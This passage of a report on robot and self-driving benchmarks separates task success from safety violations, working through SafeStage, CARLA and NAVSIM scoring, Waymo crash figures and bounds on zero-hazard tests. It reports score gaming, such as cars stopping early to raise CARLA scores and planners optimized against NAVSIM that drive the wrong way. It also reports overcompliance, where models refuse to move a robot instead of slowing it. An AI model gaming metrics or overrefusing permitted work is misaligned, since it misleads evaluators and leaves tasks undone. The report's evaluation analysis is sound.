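Hygiene-NSP, the researchers' own planner, uses GPT-5.6-Sol only to interpret the request. A program then replays the record of contacts to determine what is contaminated, and a constraint solver searches for a plan. None of its plans broke a rule. In all 35 failures, it either found no plan or wrongly classified the task as impossible. Failing this way is safer than producing a plan that breaks a rule, but the meal still isn't made.

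The perfect record applies only to the rules as written. Chen and colleagues derived the rules from scientific studies and public-health guidance, then used the same rules to judge the plans. If contamination spreads in a way the rules leave out, neither the planner nor the evaluation will detect it. The tasks were also symbolic and included perfect information about contacts, which a real robot would have to obtain from its sensors.

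Some recent systems for robot arms do keep records of this kind. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated grill task in which putting meat on a plate counts as success only if the robot's history shows that it cooked the meat first. *MEM* (2026) gives physical robots a written memory of earlier events and a short-term memory of what their cameras have seen. With both, the robots could set up a recipe, clean a kitchen and make a grilled cheese sandwich, in tasks that required them to remember events for up to fifteen minutes. Contamination can last much longer, so a robot that cut chicken at lunchtime would need a record in the evening of whether anyone had washed the knife.

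### Robots in real kitchens

The most established cooking robots are specialized machines. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that some Chinese restaurant chains already use automated stir-fry machines at scale. China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026) describes one in Changsha that makes chilli fried pork in just over two minutes, with AI controlling the heat, timing and seasoning. A designer can rule out many mistakes, such as contaminating a salad, by limiting which tasks and ingredients such a machine handles.

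General-purpose robots can fail in more ways. According to *Perspective on Utilizing Foundation Models for Laboratory Automation in Materials Research* (2025), nobody had yet fully achieved an autonomous cooking system, although a PR2 robot had carried out a new recipe. Single steps could also fail. In the *ALOHA2 Robot Kitchen Application Scenario Reproduction Report* (2025), a two-armed robot placed a pan on an induction cooker in eight of ten trials. In the other two, it failed to grasp the pan or dropped it.

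By 2026, robots could handle a wider range of kitchen tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a model that combines skills from different tasks to operate kitchen appliances it hasn't used before. Its success can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. In an early air-fryer experiment, rewording the instructions for half an hour raised the success rate from 5% to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*.

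Robots have also begun to prepare food in homes. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that a SeeLight S1 robot fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes in a model apartment. The first 100 of these robots have entered household testing.

Another air-fryer experiment shows that an ordinary kitchen action can be irreversible for a particular robot. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a robot opened the fryer's drawer, put a banana in the basket and closed the drawer. The robot couldn't reach into the basket, so a person had to take the banana out before the next run. If the robot had put in the wrong food, it would have needed help to correct the mistake.

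The evidence from these robots mostly concerns whether they can perform the task. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that restaurant operators typically want a success rate above 95% before they commit to a robot. A robot could meet that target with a contaminated gripper if success means only that the right food reaches the plate. A survey by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, also found little formal support for the safety of long tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, as cooking does.

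Demonstrations can also hide how much a person contributes. In November 2026, the founder of Tau Robotics published an uncut video, at four times normal speed, of a humanoid robot making him a burger and tidying up. Edwards (2026) explains in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* that a remote operator was guiding the robot's AI control systems. An operator knows basic kitchen hygiene, so the video doesn't show whether the robot alone would have kept raw meat away from the lettuce.

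## Reporting task success and safety separately

Most robot tests would count a burger on a plate as a success, even if raw meat had touched the lettuce. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *SENTINEL* that benchmarks for household robots controlled by language models mostly score task completion. Hazards such as fires are either missing from the simulations or counted as failed tasks, which puts a robot that started a fire in the same category as one that couldn't find a spoon.

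Whether a run reached its goal and whether it violated a safety constraint are separate questions, so a run can have four outcomes:

| | No violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | *Safe success*: the robot serves a clean burger | *Unsafe success*: it serves a burger with contaminated lettuce |
| Goal not reached | *Safe failure*: it stops because there are no buns | *Unsafe failure*: it burns the only bun and leaves the burner on |

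For run i out of N, let Sᵢ be 1 if the robot reached the goal and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if it violated a constraint and 0 otherwise. Then:

- success rate = ΣSᵢ / N
- violation rate = ΣVᵢ / N
- safe success rate = ΣSᵢ(1 − Vᵢ) / N
- unsafe success rate = ΣSᵢVᵢ / N

The success rate is the sum of the safe and unsafe success rates. The success rate and the violation rate alone don't show how many successful runs included a violation. If 90% of runs succeed and 10% include a violation, the safe success rate is 80% if every violation happened in a successful run and 90% if every violation happened in a failed one.

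### Hazards before, during and after a task

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured all four rates on 97 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task has a direct but unsafe way to reach the goal and at least one safe way. In one task, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is resting on the can. If the robot picks up the can straight away, it completes the task but makes the bottle fall.

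In 27 of the tasks, like this one, the hazard exists before the robot starts. Another 40 concern hazards during the movement, such as carrying a dumbbell over a pair of glasses. The other 30 concern what the robot leaves behind, such as a bottle too close to the edge of a shelf. The simulation continues for five seconds after the robot reaches the goal, in case something slides or falls.

For hazards that exist at the start, the benchmark records a moment of commitment. This is when moving the target could first break the relation that keeps the scene safe, for example when the can leaves the table. The run contains a violation if the robot hasn't dealt with the bottle by then. Reaching for the can or gripping it doesn't count as commitment unless that already destabilizes the bottle. A program can therefore detect these violations from a recording.

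Luo and colleagues tested four learned policies (π0.5, GR00T N1.7, DreamZero and Cosmos3), running each policy 30 times on each task. The table shows the combined results with ordinary instructions.

| Hazard | Success | Safe success | Unsafe success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 30.5% | 3.8% | 26.7% | 91.8% |
| During the task | 34.8% | 17.1% | 17.7% | 67.9% |
| After the task | 35.2% | 5.6% | 29.7% | 52.1% |
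| All tasks | 33.7% | 9.8% | 23.9% | 69.7% |

In 23.9% of all runs, the robot succeeded unsafely. That is about 71% of the successful runs.

A general reminder to complete the task safely raised the safe success rate from 9.84% to 10.11%, which is less than the typical variation between the three versions of the scenes. The rate fell to 5.9% with a more specific prompt that named the hazard and told the robot, for example, to move the bottle first.

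The specific prompt also reduced the unsafe success rate, from 23.9% to 16.1%, but because the robots succeeded less often. The violation rate rose from 69.7% to 71.6%, so the share of runs that failed unsafely must have risen from 45.8% to 55.5%.

Luo and colleagues designed every task to provoke a mistake, so the 71% figure doesn't estimate how often robots succeed unsafely in ordinary homes. The benchmark also checks for only one kind of hazard per task, so a "safe" success may include some other accident. Its automatic judgments seem reliable, however. On 240 recorded runs, the automatic checker found 99% of the violations that human reviewers saw, and the reviewers agreed with 96% of the violations it reported.

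Making a task easier can also raise the success rate while lowering the safe success rate. In *ResponsibleRobotBench*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked language models to plan for a simulated robot that had to water a plant after moving a nearby power strip out of the way. When the researchers made the watering can easier to grasp, the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an older model, rose from 64% to 100%, but its safe success rate fell from 36% to zero.

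### Two robots, 1,000 runs each

Suppose two robots each carry out the same task 1,000 times.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe successes | 850 | 700 |
| Unsafe successes | 50 | 0 |
| Safe failures | 50 | 300 |
| Unsafe failures | 50 | 0 |
| **Success rate** | 90% | 70% |
| **Safe success rate** | 85% | 70% |
| **Success rate × share of runs without a violation** | 81% | 70% |
| **Violation rate** | 10% | 0% |

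Robot A scores higher than robot B on success rate, safe success rate and the product of success and safety. But robot A violated a constraint in 100 runs, while robot B never violated one.

Robot A scores higher on the safe success rate because that measure counts all other outcomes the same. Of robot A's 150 runs that were not safe successes, 100 involved a violation, while none of robot B's 300 did. The product has a different weakness, since it reduces robot A's score by a tenth for its violations, the same reduction as for losing a tenth of its successes.

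Choosing robot A means accepting 100 violations in return for 200 more completed tasks. That might be reasonable if a violation means water on the worktop, but not if it means a burnt child. If each completed task adds 1 point and each violation subtracts c points, robot A averages 0.9 − 0.1c points per run and robot B averages 0.7. Robot B scores higher when c is greater than 2. Any single score contains a trade-off of this kind, even if its designers never chose a value for c.

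A buyer could instead set a maximum violation rate and compare success rates only among the robots that meet it. A maximum of 1% would rule out robot A.

### Robots that do too little

A robot that stays switched off commits no violations but also completes no tasks, so a violation rate means little without a success rate. In Luo and colleagues' tests, GR00T had the lowest violation rate for hazards left behind after a task, at 39.3%. It also had the lowest overall success rate, at 10.6%, and the researchers suspect it rarely got as far as placing an object. Reporting how many runs reached the dangerous step would help distinguish careful robots from ineffective ones.

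A robot can also do too little by applying a rule too strictly. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, call this *overcompliance*. One of their rules limits a humanoid robot to 30% of its maximum speed when a person is within a metre. A language model overcomplies with this rule if it refuses to move the robot at all instead of slowing it to 30%. They describe a system with no violations but frequent overcompliance as "safe but unproductive".

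Bajrami and colleagues tested four language models in 40 text-only sessions of 100 commands each. Giving the models a shortened history of the conversation reduced the average number of behavioural issues by 42% to 57% for the three cloud-based models. But it also nearly doubled full safety violations for one of these models, GPT-4o-mini, from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. Reporting only the total number of issues would have hidden this increase.

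Zhang and colleagues found that safety instructions can make a robot more likely to fail its task safely. On four tasks, such as lighting a candle near flour, instructions that emphasized avoiding the risk increased the share of runs that ended safely for all three models tested. The share of runs that completed the task safely rose by 28 percentage points for one model and 3 for another, but fell by 38 for GPT-4o. The share of GPT-4o's runs that ended safely without completing the task rose from 7% to 52%.

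A robot should sometimes refuse a task. Five of Zhang and colleagues' 23 tasks have an unsafe goal, such as cutting a battery with a knife. Including such tasks in an overall success rate would count obeying as a success, so the results for these tasks need a separate line.

### Driving scores that merge progress and collisions

Driving benchmarks often combine progress and safety in one number, which makes it easy to rank planners. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, judges short driving plans against recorded traffic. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give its formula for one scene:

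score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

NC is normally 0 if the car causes a collision and 1 if it doesn't, and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC measures whether a collision is imminent, EP measures progress, and C measures comfort. All values lie between 0 and 1.

Defenders of this formula point out that it prevents good progress from compensating for a collision. *DriveFuture* (2026) argues that multiplication makes safety violations dominate the final score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) adds that comfort and progress can be traded against each other, but breaking one of the main driving rules reduces the score to zero.

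This is true within a scene, but the benchmark then averages over all scenes. A car that causes a collision in 5 of 100 scenes and drives perfectly in the other 95 scores 0.95. A car that never collides but makes only 80% of the possible progress in every scene scores (5 + 4 + 2)/12, or about 0.92, so it ranks below the car with five collisions.

Some evidence also suggests that the merged score is useful. Wang and colleagues compared the NAVSIM scores of eight planners with their scores on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in which the car drives a whole route and other vehicles react to it. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.90. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path, had no significant correlation with driving scores in a separate set of seven planners.

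But the Bench2Drive score also combines progress with safety, so this agreement doesn't show that either score measures safety well. In the same comparison, progress alone correlated at 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, and collision avoidance alone at 0.45. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision record in NAVSIM, ranked third overall in NAVSIM and fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower Bench2Drive rank to penalties for slow driving. SparseDriveV2 lost three times as many points for collisions in NAVSIM as SafeDrive did, but ranked first in Bench2Drive.

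A score that combines task success and safety can also reward a robot for abandoning its task. CARLA, a driving simulator with a public ranking, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor. Each infraction used to multiply this factor by a number below 1. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) showed that a car could therefore raise its score by stopping early to avoid further infractions. The organizers acknowledged that entrants were looking for the best moment to stop, and changed the formula in March 2025.

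CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current penalty factor as 1/(1 + Σcⱼnⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight. The weight is 1 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. If a car hits another vehicle every kilometre on a 10-kilometre route, its factor is 0.125. Under the old method, the factor would be about 0.006, assuming each collision multiplied the score by 0.6, as in Bench2Drive.

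| Car stops after | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

The car did best under the old formula by stopping after 2 kilometres, but under the new one it does best by finishing the route, even though it hits ten vehicles. The change prevents entrants from improving their ranking by stopping early, but it also rewards a dangerous car for continuing. CARLA publishes route completion and each type of infraction separately. Readers may need these figures because a car that finishes a route after hitting one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route without a mistake.

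Bench2Drive also reports a safe success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that this figure does not reflect how severe the failures are.

Scores become less reliable when developers train planners to maximize them. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the original NAVSIM score, which gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. The study compared 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical on everything the score measures. In each pair, one plan went the wrong way, by 8.8 metres on average, but the average scores differed by only about 0.00002.

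Zhu and colleagues also compared planners before and after training on such scores. One planner's score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with the driving direction fell from 98.0% to 96.7% and its planned paths became much less smooth. Another planner improved on both its score and its compliance with the driving direction, so such training doesn't always worsen behaviour that the score doesn't measure.

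A newer version of the NAVSIM score includes driving direction and traffic lights. According to *PlanWAM* (2026), it also gives the planner full marks for any part of the score where the human driver in the recording got zero.

### Crashes per mile and closed freeways

Companies that operate driverless cars usually report crashes per mile. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

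In November 2026, California nevertheless banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

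The crash figures and the ban are consistent. A car that drives through a closed construction site without hitting anyone violates a safety constraint but adds nothing to the crash count. If it then delivers its passenger, the trip is an unsafe success. Waymo had also carried passengers on California's freeways for only about a year, so an average over all its miles may be a poor measure of its safety on freeways.

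A crash rate per mile also leaves out the trips that a service can't offer. During the pause, Waymo's cars drive no freeway miles without a specialist at the wheel. The pause therefore can't worsen their driverless freeway crash rate, but it would affect passengers who need a freeway trip.

Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Sataua two more reasons for caution. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so earlier versions drove many of the recorded miles. Remote staff also help the cars when they have problems, so the figures reflect the combined performance of the cars and the staff.

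### What zero hazards prove

Crashes are common enough to count over millions of miles, but many robot tests record no hazards at all. A robot with a small risk of causing harm can easily complete a short test without doing so. If each run independently has a probability p of a hazard, the probability of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

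(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is approximately −ln 0.05. If the true risk were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no hazards in the test would have been less than 5%.

| Test without a hazard or violation | Runs | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar rover, simplified trials with correct sensors | 21,000 | 0.014% |
| Lunar rover, simplified trials with up to 2% sensor errors | 5,000 | 0.06% |
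| Robot B | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Lunar rover, full simulation | 58 | 5% |

A rover with a 5% risk of a hazardous action per mission would have about a 40% chance of at least one in ten missions. The 58 runs alone are too few to rule out a risk this high. The researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a hazard to lower the bound to 0.1%.

The bound also depends on which runs could have produced a hazard. The 58 runs contained 23 proposals of an irreversible action with unverified preconditions, including four that the researchers inserted, so at least 35 runs had none. The rover's software withheld all 23. If each proposal counts as an independent test, the upper bound on the chance that the software lets one through is 12%.

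The 21,000 trials give a much lower bound, but only for a simulation with error-free sensors. Huang and colleagues had already proved that no hazardous action could occur under those conditions, so the trials mainly tested whether the software matched the proof. They provide little evidence of how the rover would perform in real dust and shadows.

Repeating a test in the same surroundings adds less evidence than the formula suggests, because the runs aren't independent samples of the places where the robot will work. A thousand safe runs in one kitchen don't show that a robot is safe in a kitchen with a different stove.

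The upper bound rises with each observed hazard, to about 4.7/n for one hazard in n runs and about 6.3/n for two. The rover trials with 5% sensor errors had two hazardous runs in 1,000, so the observed rate was 0.2% but the upper bound is about 0.6%.

### What a report should contain

The four outcomes leave out some differences that matter to users, such as whether a safe failure was a justified stop. The rover's 50% success rate in the simplified trials of the lunar repair is misleading on its own, because all but 13 of the other trials ended in a certified hold after Earth refused permission.

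A success may also depend on a person's help. On tasks that involved a knife and a person, Zhang and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o the option of asking for help raised its safe success rate from zero to 88%. But a combined penalty score, where lower is better, rose slightly, from 10,200 to 10,750. The score adds 10,000 for each request and 10,000 for any run that isn't a safe success, so one request raises it as much as an unsafe run does.

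The number of requests for help also matters. In one of these tasks, GPT-4o asked for help in 88 of 100 runs and completed the task in 80 of those, but it made 168 requests in total.

Safe failures also differ in whether the job can still be finished. If robot B stopped 300 times with its materials intact, a person could finish the job, but if it sawed 300 boards too short, the boards are lost, even though nobody was hurt. A report should therefore count runs that ended in a dead end separately, whether or not they were safe.

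| What to report | Details to include | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes | Number of safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures | Assuming that a successful robot is safe |
| Violations | Type and severity, with an upper bound even if there were none | Treating a spill like a fire, or zero observed hazards as zero risk |
| Opportunities for harm | Runs that reached the dangerous step, or miles driven on each type of road | Mistaking an inactive robot for a careful one |
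| Holds | Number of stops, the reason for each and whether it came with a proof | Treating a justified stop as a breakdown |
| Requests for help | Runs with a request, total requests and tasks completed afterwards | Crediting the robot with a person's work |
| Irreversible failures | Runs that ended in a dead end, and what was lost | Treating a ruined part like a missed grasp |
| Assumptions behind each guarantee | Conditions on the model, sensors and other agents, and how often each failed in tests | Applying a proof to situations it doesn't cover |
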